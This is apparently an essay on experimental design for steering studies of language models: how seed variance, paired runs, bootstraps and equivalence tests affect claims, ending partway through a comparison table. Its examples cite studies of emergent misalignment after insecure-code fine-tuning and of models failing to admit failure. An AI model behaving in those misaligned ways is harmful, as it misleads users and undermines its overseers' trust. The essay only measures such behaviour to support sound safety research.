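Changing one row in one batch moved the final weights almost half as far as using a new seed did. The distance between the two runs' weights was only 0.4% of the seed-to-seed distance after fifty steps, but it reached most of its final value by the middle of training. The passage in that row had its clearest effect on predictions when the weights had barely separated.

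Speck and Shepard point out a flaw in the ratio for distance. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, which puts their weights far apart. This inflates the distance between seeds, so 44.1% is an underestimate. The low barrier suggests that the treated and untreated models ended in much the same valley.

The distance did not depend on the passage either. The distances for the three treated conditions stayed within 2% of one another at every checkpoint, even though the random characters had changed the gradient about 10% more than the fluent passages did. The row seems to have set off a divergence whose eventual size depended little on the row's content. A change to a single weight might have had the same effect, but none of the four conditions tested that.

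### Adding a run with a tiny perturbation

A deterministic pair gives the single-run effect exactly, apart from the error in scoring a finite number of answers. If the untreated model scores 62 for malice and the steered one 48, the effect of steering for this s is −14. The vector's connection with malice may not account for all 14 points, because turning on the vector also disturbs the run, and part of the change may be divergence that any small disturbance would have caused.

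An extra control run can measure how far two runs diverge without the intervention. The experimenter copies the untreated run at the point where the intervention would begin, makes a change too small to matter in itself, such as altering the last few digits of one weight, and trains the copy with no vector and everything else the same. The difference between this copy and the original untreated run is the divergence that arises without the vector. Repeating the procedure with other weights shows how large this divergence tends to be, and perturbing the treated run in the same way shows the spread among treated runs.

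Suppose five perturbed repeats of each run give these malice scores:

| | Original run | Perturbed repeats | Mean of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 62 | 55, 66, 59, 71, 50 | 60.5 |
| Treated | 48 | 41, 57, 44, 60, 53 | 50.5 |

A single perturbation lowered the untreated score by 12 points, nearly as much as steering did. The average effect around this s is −10, so about 4 of the original 14 points seem to come from chance variation in these two runs. With so few repeats, the −10 itself has a standard error of about 4. If the perturbed repeats had all stayed within a point of the originals, we could fairly attribute nearly all of the −14 to the vector.

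Ten extra runs for one seed are necessary only for a claim about a particular model. Over many seeds, divergence should raise the score about as often as it lowers it, so it adds noise to the average effect but no bias. With ten pairs, researchers could train one additional, perturbed untreated run per seed, which increases the number of runs by 50%. The differences between the two untreated runs for each seed should average about zero. Their spread indicates how much of the variation in the single-run effects comes from divergence and how much precision the study gains from pairing.

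Such an arm might have helped explain one of Speck and Shepard's results. At the end of training, their largest difference between a treated run and its untreated counterpart was on a passage the treated run had never trained on. It was 0.052 nats, in the same direction for all eight seeds. Speck and Shepard attribute it to drift shared by the treated runs. Random divergence should have gone in different directions for different seeds, so I suspect the drift came from the other 830 tokens of the replacement row, which were the same in every treated run. If runs with a tiny perturbation had shown the same drift, my explanation would be wrong.

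A perturbation can be so small that rounding removes it. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only two or three significant digits, so adding a millionth of a steering vector to the activations would usually change nothing, and the "perturbed" run would be a copy of the untreated one. Hashing the other weights a few steps later shows whether the change has spread. The direction of the perturbation can matter as well. Kwok and colleagues found that, after the first part of training, networks were more sensitive to a perturbation along the gradient of a random batch than to one in a random direction. Trying both kinds at two or three sizes guards against a falsely reassuring result.

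The tiny perturbation shows how much the score moves when nothing of substance has changed. A study that claims the trait direction matters also needs a run with a random vector at full strength, to test whether any vector of that length would have lowered malice, perhaps by making learning harder in general.

When training isn't deterministic, gradients can differ slightly between runs with the same seed, as NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* explains. Kwok and colleagues produced divergence with even smaller changes, so training the untreated model several times from one seed serves much the same purpose as perturbing it deliberately. However, the experimenter can no longer measure the intervention's exact effect on a single run.

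## Measuring how much learned behavior varies between seeds

Whether a 14-point fall in malice is large depends on how much untreated runs with different seeds usually differ. Researchers can measure this variation by training the untreated recipe many times. The amount they find depends heavily on the metric, because runs with almost the same loss and accuracy can differ greatly in the behaviors that steering and ablation aim to control.

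### Loss and accuracy vary less than behavior

Pretraining loss barely changes between seeds. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) trained language models of four sizes on 200 million tokens and fitted a curve to their losses to predict the loss of an infinitely large model. The predicted loss was 3.43, and it varied by at most 0.02 (about 0.6%) across three seeds. Extrapolation tends to magnify noise, so the losses of the individual models were probably about as steady.

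Models with equal losses can still make different predictions. Kim and colleagues also trained several 300-million-parameter models that differed only in their seeds, and averaged the outputs. An average of just three had a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single model of unlimited size. If the three had made the same predictions, averaging them would not have lowered the loss.

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) directly measured one behavior, admitting failure, on a puzzle that asks the model to combine four numbers into an expression that equals a target. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 865 correct solutions and 135 failed searches that end with an admission of failure. They then started 20 reinforcement learning runs from this model, each with a different seed and 300 steps long. The reward depended only on solving the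 puzzle, so it did not directly favor or penalize admitting failure.

They then sampled 480 answers from each finished model, on 20 fixed puzzles. The share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49%, while the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. They found similar gaps elsewhere (SD is the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points):

| Model and task | Runs | Failures admitted | SD | Tasks solved | SD |
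|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 20 | 26–90% | 18.5 | 34–49% | 4.7 |
| OLMo 1B, arithmetic | 20 | 7–90% | 25.5 | 38–49% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0–99% | 34.9 | 46–61% | 4.4 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 19 | 0–77% | 28.1 | 15–56% | 12.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic, different algorithm | 8 | 67–81% | 4.7 | 23–26% | 1.3 |

In the first row, accuracy and candor were essentially uncorrelated across runs (r ≈ −0.03), so picking runs with matching accuracy would not have produced runs with matching candor.

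Some of the spread comes from how the researchers scored admissions of failure. Their main detector searches for phrases such as "unable to find", so it can miss admissions worded differently. With the broadest set of detectors, the standard deviation in the first row fell from 18.5 to 11.3 points, which is still more than twice the standard deviation for accuracy. Gemma and Phi models didn't show the large spread, in trials with only three runs each.

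### Emergent misalignment in twelve models

The measurements closest to the outcomes of steering studies are of emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow narrow fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They trained a second copy of each model on secure code and repeated everything with another seed. Each fine-tuned model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and a judge model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The effect is the mean score after secure code minus the mean score after insecure code.

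Two of the 12 models showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds, and three with only one. The other seven showed none.

| Model | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

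Schreiber and Goldstein call the first two models consistent and the last three inconsistent, but these labels don't reliably show how much the effect varies between seeds. The two DeepSeek-V3.1 effects are 1.36 points apart, a wider gap than in any of the inconsistent models. DeepSeek-V3.1 counts as consistent because both effects are large enough to be significant. Conversely, a significant effect of 2.06 and a nonsignificant effect of 0.99 may not differ significantly from each other.

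The size of the gaps is more informative. Pooling the five pairs gives a standard deviation of about 0.66 points for one measured effect. This figure includes scoring noise and the randomness of both the secure and the insecure run, and it comes from only the five models that showed an effect. Even so, an experimenter with one seed could easily mistake a method that has no effect on Llama-3.1-70B's misalignment for one that halves it.

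The second seed gave the larger effect in all five models in the table. This could be chance, since all five models would agree about one time in 16 if each seed were equally likely to give the larger effect. Alternatively, each seed may have put the examples in the same order for every model, and the second seed's order happened to be more harmful.

The seed also affected when the misalignment appeared. In Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint with no significant effect was step 24 of 40 for one seed and step 12 for the other. Evaluating this model at step 20 would have detected misalignment with one seed but not the other. Part of that difference may be noise in the tests, since a checkpoint counts as safe whenever its effect is not significant.

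### Seeds, arithmetic and later random draws

A new seed changes many things at once. Feng and colleagues also varied two narrower sources of randomness while keeping the seed and puzzle order fixed.

The first was low-level arithmetic. Each training step uses 32 answers, which a GPU can process all at once, in smaller groups, or one at a time, adding up the gradients. In exact arithmetic the total gradient would be the same however the answers are split, but rounding makes it differ. Across six ways of splitting the answers, the share of failures admitted ranged from 19% to 85%, while the share of puzzles solved ranged only from 33% to 46%. In all five attempts, repeating a run with the same split gave a bit-for-bit identical result.

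The standard deviation across the six splits is about 25 points, compared with 18.5 across the 20 seeds. Six runs are too few to show that rounding matters more than the seed, but it can clearly matter about as much. This is a serious problem for paired runs, because if the treated run processes its answers in smaller groups than the untreated run with the same seed, the two runs' behavior could differ by 60 points even when the intervention does nothing.

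The other source of variation was randomness later in training. Feng and colleagues saved the complete training state at step 150 and continued from it ten times, changing only the random draws that generate answers. The ten finished models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures, the widest spread among eight such experiments. The median standard deviation across the eight was 10 points. That makes the variance 100 for a typical set of continuations, compared with about 340 for complete retrainings, so roughly 30% of the variance can still arise in the second half of training.

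This result need not contradict Kwok and colleagues' finding that networks become much less sensitive to perturbations after the early part of training. They made one small change and kept every later batch the same, whereas here every later draw was different and each model went on to train on its own answers, which can reinforce a small difference. If researchers switch on a vector halfway through reinforcement learning, the shared first half doesn't guarantee that treated and untreated runs would have ended up alike without the vector.

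### Components of variance

The error bar on a benchmark score usually covers only the choice of test items. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent weeks comparing recipes for teaching models to reason in Greek before they retrained one recipe with different seeds:

| | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
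| Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Greek share of reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The average scores span 7.7 points, more than any difference between recipes that the researchers were trying to explain. They estimate the benchmark's sampling error at ±3.4 points and describe the variation from training as roughly twice that. This ratio is very uncertain because it rests on three runs. Their scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but if scores follow a bell curve, they are compatible with a true value anywhere from about 2 to 28. The scores also look more like two ordinary runs and one collapse than like draws from a bell curve.

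To separate the sources of variation properly, researchers need several runs, several test items and repeated trials of each item. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, did this for small agents that learn to pick up a red ball in a grid world. He trained 30 seeds of each type of agent, tested them all on the same 64 maps, and replayed every map three more times with the weights fixed. The outcome of seed s on map m in replay r is

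y_smr = μ + a_s + b_m + (ab)_sm + e_smr

where μ is the overall mean. The same model suits a language model if we read "question" for "map" and "another sampled answer" for "replay". The four remaining terms each have a variance, shown here for the agent without memory, whose outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

| Term | Meaning for a language model | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| a_s, seed | Some runs show more of the trait overall | 0.0032 |
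| b_m, item | Some questions draw out the trait in every run | 0.0911 |
| (ab)_sm, interaction | A particular run reacts unusually to a particular question | 0.0184 |
| e_smr, sampling noise | The same model answers the same question differently | 0.1313 |

Replaying a map with fixed weights measures the noise alone. The interaction is how much better an agent does on a map than expected from its own average and the map's difficulty, after accounting for noise.

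Suppose an experimenter tests n_s runs on the same n_m maps, n_r times each. The variance of their mean score is

σ²_seed / n_s + σ²_interaction / (n_s n_m) + σ²_noise / (n_s n_m n_r)

The item term is missing because every run faces the same maps, so a hard map lowers all the scores together. Of the remaining terms, the number of maps reduces the interaction and the noise, but only the number of runs reduces the seed term. Putting in the agent's figures, with one attempt per map, gives:

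| Runs | Maps | Attempts in total | SD of the mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 7.4 points |
| 1 | 640 | 640 | 5.9 points |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 64 | 640 | 2.4 points |

Testing a single run on ten times as many maps reduces the uncertainty only slightly, and no number of maps can bring it below 5.7 points, the square root of the between-seed variance of 0.0032. Spreading the same 640 attempts over ten runs cuts the uncertainty by more than half.

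In the experiments on admitting failure, extra test answers would have reduced the measured spread even less. Each run's 480 answers included between 245 and 317 failures, so sampling noise accounts for a standard deviation of about 3 points. Removing that noise would lower the standard deviation between runs from 18.5 points to about 18.3. The choice of puzzles doesn't explain the spread either. Feng and colleagues picked 20 puzzles on which the starting model failed and admitted it, but on 80 other puzzles the finished models still admitted between 12% and 88% of their failures.

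If a claim extends to questions outside the test, training more runs can't replace testing on more questions. For the grid-world agent, the choice of 64 maps adds a standard deviation of about 3.8 points to the mean score, however many seeds the experimenter trains. Comparing treated and untreated runs on the same questions controls for differences in difficulty, but the measured effect still depends on the choice of questions if steering works better on some than on others.

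Sometimes the questions are the main source of uncertainty. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on harmful material from four subjects together and compared the result with a merger of four separately trained adapters. Joint training raised the log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than the merger did (95% interval 9.3 to 16.0).

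Such intervals usually come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws test prompts at random and recalculates the result. Nadaf points out that the trained models stay the same in every draw. The interval therefore reflects how much the result might change with other prompts, but not with retraining. To account for retraining, he pooled the between-seed variance from every condition he had trained more than once.

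The pooled standard deviation was 0.21 nats for the misaligned answers, 0.33 for the aligned ones and 0.18 for their difference. All are far smaller than 12.6 nats, so nearly all the uncertainty came from having only 52 distinct prompts. The result doesn't show that misbehavior is equally stable between seeds, because a judged rate depends on which answers the model writes, while the log-probability of a fixed answer is a continuous quantity, like pretraining loss.

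### When the variance is large

Behavior seems to vary most when training does little to determine it. Feng and colleagues tested this with the harmless phrase "Thanks for the question." In one version, the phrase appeared in the fine-tuning data but nothing in the prompts indicated when to use it. After reinforcement learning, some runs never used it and others used it in up to 90% of their answers. In another version, each prompt ended in one of two markers, and the model learned to use the phrase after one and omit it after the other. All 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at step 150, and 19 still did at step 300.

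The Greek experiments fit this pattern. The training data contained tens of thousands of examples of reasoning in Greek, and the models from all three seeds learned to do it, although their scores on logic questions differed by up to 20 points. In a steering study, every training example often shows the wanted trait, while the unwanted trait may appear only on questions unlike the training data. The unwanted trait, which researchers care about most, is then likely to vary more between seeds. If every answer in the dataset is malicious, scores for malice may vary less, at least on similar questions.

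Thresholds can also enlarge the variation. Suppose malice scores average 50 and differ between runs by only a few points. If scores above 50 count as bad, half the runs are bad. A similar jump can happen inside a model that chooses between fixed answers. In one of the Greek recipes, a new seed cut the share of true statements that the model labeled true from 84.7% to 17.3%, without affecting the other classes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute this to a shift in the model's default from "true" to "unknown", rather than a loss of reasoning ability.

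A threshold also magnifies measurement noise. Reveron-Fonseca counted an agent as having acquired the task once two successive test scores passed a cutoff, usually 75%. For the agents with memory, evaluation noise made up 16% of the variance between seeds in final success, but 76% of the variance in whether they counted as having acquired the task. Replaying the saved checkpoints changed this classification for 8 of the 30 runs. Extra evaluations do help with such a measure, because little of its variance comes from training.

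Nadaf reports that the judge scoring misalignment used only about ten distinct scores, so the share of answers below 30 mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score. Reporting the mean score alongside the share of bad answers makes it easier to tell whether runs really differ or just fall on either side of a cutoff.

Longer training can also widen the spread. In the main set of 20 runs on admitting failure, the standard deviation grew from 6.1 points at step 15 to 13.9 at step 150 and 18.5 at step 300, even though the average stayed between 63% and 71% throughout. The runs' ranking at step 150 had a correlation of only 0.14 with their ranking at step 300, so a check halfway through was nearly useless for predicting which models would end up candid.

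This trend has exceptions, since longer runs gave mixed results. Run length is also hard to separate from how much the model has learned. Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the coding skill, with an average of 93% of the skill in place at the last safe checkpoint. Short runs may therefore vary little between seeds because the trait hasn't yet appeared in any of them.

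Most of these standard deviations come from runs without an intervention, and the treated runs may have a different spread. Feng and colleagues repeated their 20 runs with a penalty that discouraged the model from drifting from its starting behavior on failed answers. The penalty isn't an activation intervention, but with it the standard deviation of admissions fell from 18.9 to 8.9 points on a fresh sample of answers, while the average hardly changed. Slower learning explains part of the drop, because the unpenalized runs had a standard deviation of 13.9 points at the earlier checkpoint where they solved about as many puzzles as the penalized runs. A study with many untreated runs but only one treated run could not have detected this drop.

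## Choosing the number of runs and analyzing them

When scores vary by 10 or 20 points between seeds, one steered and one unsteered model can easily end up 14 points apart even if the vector does nothing. Training more models of each kind reduces the uncertainty about the average effect. Training them in pairs that share a seed may reduce it further, but only if a seed affects the steered and unsteered models in similar ways.

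### What sharing a seed gains

Suppose an experimenter trains n steered and n unsteered models, and let σ₁ and σ₀ be the standard deviations of their scores between runs. If every run has an unrelated seed, the estimate of the average effect is the difference between the two group means, with variance

(σ₁² + σ₀²) / n

If the runs come in n pairs, the experimenter subtracts within each pair, dᵢ = Y(1, sᵢ) − Y(0, sᵢ), and averages the differences. This estimate is also unbiased, and its variance is

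(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀) / n

where ρ is the correlation, across seeds, between the steered and unsteered scores. When ρ is above zero, seeds that score high without steering tend to score high with it, and the shared part cancels in the subtraction. When ρ is negative, pairing makes the estimate noisier.

Pairing runs by seed can make estimates much more precise. Sharma trained the simulated economy's government with and without a basic income on 22 shared seeds and found correlations between paired runs of 0.68 to 0.99. Under one training objective, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, by 0.039. The paired 95% interval is −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as unrelated gives −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. If the standard deviations are equal with and without the basic income, pairing multiplies the effective number of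 runs by 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between paired runs. For this comparison ρ was 0.96, so the 44 runs gave about as much precision as a thousand unpaired ones.

Sharma adds that pairing costs nothing when ρ is zero. That is true of the variance but not of the confidence interval, because the experimenter has to estimate the variance from the runs. Five pairs give only five differences to estimate it from, which leaves four degrees of freedom, while two separate groups of five leave eight. With fewer degrees of freedom, the multiplier t that turns a standard error into an interval is larger. As an illustration, take a standard deviation of 10 points in each group and five runs per group:

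| Analysis | Standard error | t | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6.3 | 2.31 | 14.6 points |
| Paired, ρ = 0 | 6.3 | 2.78 | 17.6 points |
| Paired, ρ = 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.78 | 11.1 points |

Pairing helps here only if ρ is above about 0.31. The threshold is about 0.58 with three pairs, 0.14 with ten and 0.04 with thirty.

### Why the correlation may be low

Sharma suggests that the correlations were high because learning settled into one of a few tax regimes. The seed probably determined which one, and the basic income only adjusted the policy within it. Steering from the first training step may not preserve the seed's influence in this way. Kwok and colleagues found that even tiny changes early in training can make two runs diverge. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that changing one weight by a single bit, the smallest change the number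 format allows, made the finished models vary about as much as other sources of randomness did. A steering vector is a far larger disturbance. If a seed affects malice through a long chain of small accidents, the vector replaces that chain with another, and ρ falls towards zero. More of the seed's effect may survive if it comes from something harder to disturb, such as which examples come last.

The later an intervention begins, the more the runs have in common. In the reinforcement learning runs that varied in admitting failure, about 30% of the variance arose after the halfway point. If a vector switched on at that point disturbed the runs no more than fresh random draws did, ρ would be about 0.7.

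Measured same-seed correlations vary widely. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, report values from −0.51 to +0.80 in comparisons of small image networks trained with different optimizers or activation functions, and of BERT models trained with different learning rates or for different lengths of time. The image networks had correlations of −0.23 and −0.44. At −0.23, a matched design would need 18 pairs, while an unmatched one would need 14 runs per method. At −0.44, the numbers are 14 pairs and 10 runs per method. In Reveron-Fonseca's comparison of agents with and without memory, the standard deviations and the paired interval imply a correlation of about zero, although the two runs in each of the 30 pairs shared a seed.

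ρ can also depend on how the experimenter measures the outcome. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) compares two training recipes on the same divisions of the data. Their scores had a correlation of 0.954 across divisions at full precision but only 0.675 after compression to 8-bit numbers.

So researchers have to measure ρ for their own setup. They can calculate it from the paired runs, using the standard deviation of each group and of the differences. The estimate is rough, though. With ten pairs, a measured ρ of 0.6 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.89. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013), on simulated factories and call centers, repeats textbook advice that the only way to learn how much shared random numbers helped is to rerun the simulation without them. This seems too pessimistic, since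 the paired runs already provide an estimate.

Sharing seeds requires no extra computation, so it is reasonable to share them anyway and decide beforehand how to analyze the runs. An unpaired analysis of paired runs gives intervals that are too wide if ρ is positive and too narrow if it is negative. With ten or more pairs, the paired analysis is safer, since even at ρ = 0 it increases the interval's half-width only from 9.4 to 10.1 points in the example.

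### One score per run, and which prompts to count

The simplest sound analysis averages each model's answers into one score, then compares the scores. Skipping the averaging can make random variation between runs look like strong evidence of an effect. Suppose one steered and one unsteered model each give 200 answers, the answers have a standard deviation of 30, and the mean scores differ by 14 points. Treating the answers as 400 independent observations gives a 95% interval of about 8 to 20 points for the difference. But if scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10, two unsteered models would differ by at least 14 points about a third of the time.

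A run's saved checkpoints need averaging too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, averages over the checkpoints in each phase of a run before comparing seeds. It then uses a sign-flip test, which computes how often the total difference would be at least as large as the one observed if each pair's difference had a random sign. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25 with three pairs, 0.0625 with five, and 0.031 with six.

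If a claim extends to prompts outside the test, the interval must reflect both the choice of runs and the choice of prompts. A two-level bootstrap does this:

1. Draw n seeds at random with replacement, keeping the steered and unsteered run of each seed together.
2. Draw the same number of prompts as in the test, again with replacement, and use this one draw for every run.
3. Recalculate the average effect.
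4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

*OSCC* (2026) points out that resampling the two arms separately, rather than as pairs, discards the covariance that the paired design is meant to measure.

Knopov and Shvai tested an unpaired version of this bootstrap in simulations. When runs varied a lot, the common shortcut of resampling only test items gave nominal 95% intervals that contained the true difference about 53% of the time, regardless of the number of runs. The two-level intervals contained it 84% of the time with two runs per method and 94% to 95% of the time with five to eight. For two or three runs, Knopov and Shvai recommend an ordinary t interval on the run scores instead.

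Including prompt variance when the claim doesn't require it wastes runs. On one language task, models from different seeds mostly got the same items right, so their scores differed less than the usual item-sampling formula would suggest. Including prompt variance there would have raised the required number of runs from 5 to 20 per method.

In other settings, as in Nadaf's experiments, the test sample is the limiting factor. In *Beyond Differences* (2026), which evaluates models that estimate treatment effects, the choice of test data accounted for a median of 88% of the variance in paired differences on one metric.

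### Rare bad runs and scores with two humps

Five harmless steered models are weak evidence that steering reliably prevents bad runs. If a fraction p of steered runs is bad, the chance that n runs are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives the 95% upper bound on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of five runs is bad, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of bad runs is 45%, and if none of ten is bad, it is 26%. Showing at the same confidence level that the rate is below 5% takes 59 runs with no bad ones.

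*An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used the rate of bad runs as its main outcome. Each setting was trained with 20 seeds, and a run counted as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats per token above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. None of the 20 runs on clean data diverged, which still allows a true rate of up to 14%. When 5% of the tokens in a deep model's data were random, 3 of 20 runs diverged (15%). That difference alone is inconclusive (p ≈ 0.23). The better evidence that noise causes divergence is that the rate rose with the amount of noise at every model size.

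When runs are paired, McNemar's test compares the rates of bad runs using only the pairs in which one run is good and the other bad. If steering makes no difference, either run is equally likely to be the bad one. It takes six such pairs, all favoring steering, to reach p = 0.031, so five pairs are too few to show a change in the rate at the usual 5% level. With unpaired runs and true bad-run rates of 60% and 20%, an experimenter needs about 23 runs per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

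Rare bad runs can also make a test of the average effect misleading. Suppose steering lowers malice by 5 points for nine seeds in ten and raises it by 45 for the tenth, so the average effect is zero. But 35% of studies with ten pairs would include no harmful seeds. In those studies, all ten differences would favor steering, and a sign-flip test would give a p-value of 0.002. The test assumes that the differences are symmetric about zero when there is no average effect, which is false here. A t interval also fails in these studies because the sample includes none of the seeds that cause most of the variation.

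Plotting every run's score is the best way to see whether the runs split into two groups, which the mean hides. If they do, the share of runs in the higher-scoring group is more useful than the mean. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) proposes another summary, the share of pairs of runs in which one method beats the other. This works for score distributions of any shape but ignores the size of the differences. In the example just given, steering would win 90% of the pairs and still have no average benefit.

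### Claiming that steering has no side effect

A nonsignificant difference is poor evidence that steering leaves the model's skills intact. With a standard deviation of 10 points and five runs per group, an unpaired test would miss a true loss of 10 points about 71% of the time. The minimum detectable effect, the true effect that the test would find 80% of the time, is about 20 points.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The experimenter first chooses a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and claims equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. For unpaired runs with standard deviation σ in each group, Knopov and Shvai derive a formula that comes to roughly

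n ≈ 17σ² / δ²

runs per group for an 80% chance of success. With σ = 10, a margin of 10 points takes about 18 runs per group, and a margin of 5 takes about 70. These are best cases, which assume that the true difference is exactly zero.

In their own earlier study, two training methods differed by less than 0.006, within the equivalence margin of 0.01, but with two runs per method the chance of establishing equivalence was only about 3%. Twelve runs per method would have been enough if the methods were truly equal, and about 42 if the true difference equaled the observed one.

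A difference can be real but too small to matter. Knopov and Shvai compared two learning rates across 25 pairs of BERT models on one task and found a difference in accuracy of 0.40 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 0.28 to 0.52. The interval excludes zero but lies well within a margin of one point. An effect smaller than the usual gap between runs also isn't necessarily zero. In one comparison from *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?*, 50 of 60 pairs of runs of the same recipe differed by more than the effect, but the interval for the average effect still excluded zero.

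The formula requires σ, which is usually estimated from a small pilot. Knopov and Shvai simulated such pilots by drawing runs from a collection of 1,000 image networks. Pilots of five runs per method led to studies that succeeded 60% to 66% of the time, instead of the intended 80%. One reason is that ten pilot runs miss the worst 5% of seeds 60% of the time. Using an upper confidence bound on the pilot's variance raised the success rate to between 78% and 80%, but required about one and a half times as many runs. They also warn that if a small share of runs fails outright, five runs per method will often include no failures, and the test may then show equivalence even though the true averages differ by more than the margin.

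### Fixing the analysis in advance

An experimenter who sees the results before choosing an analysis can usually find one that favors steering. A specification like the flattery study's, which already fixes the outcome and the number of runs, should also state whether the analysis is paired, what counts as a bad run, and any equivalence margin. Fixing the number of runs prevents researchers from adding pairs until the result becomes significant. In large samples, testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches raises the chance of a false positive to about 14%.

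Testing several traits or models also calls for a correction for multiple comparisons. Holm's method sorts m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. With six traits, the smallest p-value must be below 0.0083 to be significant. Researchers can leave other outcomes uncorrected if they label them as exploratory.

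Reveron-Fonseca shows how setting a threshold in advance can change a conclusion. He stated beforehand that an agent with memory should beat a memory-free agent that knew the time by at least 15 points, and he committed the analysis before testing on 64 unseen maps. The agent with memory won by 3.3 points (interval 0.9 to 6.0, corrected p = 0.041). Without the threshold, this would have counted as a significant benefit of memory, but because the margin was below 15 points, he reported that the result did not support the claim.

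### One, three, ten and thirty pairs

The following figures again assume a standard deviation of 10 points in each group:

| Pairs | 95% half-width, unpaired | 95% half-width, paired, ρ = 0.6 | Upper bound on bad steered runs if none occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 95% |
| 3 | 22.7 | 22.2 | 63% |
| 10 | 9.4 | 6.4 | 26% |
| 30 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 10% |

**One pair** of runs can give the single-run effect if training is deterministic, but it can't be used to estimate σ, the spread between seeds. A claim about the average effect therefore needs a σ from other runs of the same recipe. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) takes this approach for speech models and counts a difference between two single runs as larger than seed variation only if it exceeds 2.77σ, or 28 points when σ = 10. Its σ comes from six runs, so its thresholds are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

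**Three pairs** are enough for effects many times larger than the spread. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026), four seeds gave differences of 0.40 to 1.05 in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, while the largest standard deviation between seeds was 0.08. Three pairs are too few for smaller effects. *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026) reports a three-seed interval from −0.0114 to 0.0114 for a difference in loss. The same two methods had differed by 0.0043 on a smaller model, so the interval is too wide to distinguish a difference of that size from zero. Even five pairs require a large effect. In *DRIVE* (2026), which tests a fine-tuning method on three language models, the paired intervals exclude zero, but the average gains were large, at 1.45 to 2.00 times the standard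 deviation of the paired differences.

Ten pairs of runs can establish a moderate average effect. In the example, an unpaired test would detect a true effect of 13 points 80% of the time. Reveron-Fonseca calculates that his comparison needed 11 pairs to detect a gap of 10 points and 43 to detect a gap of 5. With a smaller standard deviation of 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that 90% power would require about 11 seeds per recipe for a difference of 6.3 points and 40 for one of 3.2. They did not have the resources for either. Ten pairs provide little information about rare failures, and they can show a change in spread only if one group's standard deviation is at least twice the other's.

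**Thirty pairs** can reveal smaller changes in spread, where one standard deviation is about 1.45 times the other, if the scores are normally distributed and the groups are roughly independent. With thirty pairs, a measured correlation of 0.6 has a confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.8, which is narrow enough to decide whether pairing is worthwhile in later studies. If steering has no effect on a skill, thirty pairs also give an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within a margin of about 8 points. Ruling out a loss of 2 or 3 points would still take hundreds of runs per group unless the skill varies much less between seeds than the trait does.

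## Checking published steering and blocking experiments

Grant and colleagues seem to have trained one model for most of their conditions, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained two or three. Both numbers are far below the ten or thirty pairs that a moderate effect requires. Some of their effects are large enough to be convincing anyway. To find out which, we can check five things in each study: what the untreated run was, what stayed the same, how many runs there were, what the error bars cover, and which claim the results support.

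| Study | Untreated run | Held fixed | Runs per condition | Error bars | Claim that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant and colleagues | Same training without the vector or prompt | Data, settings, questions, judge | Mostly one | Answers from one model | Steering greatly reduced malice in these runs, and probably does so on average |
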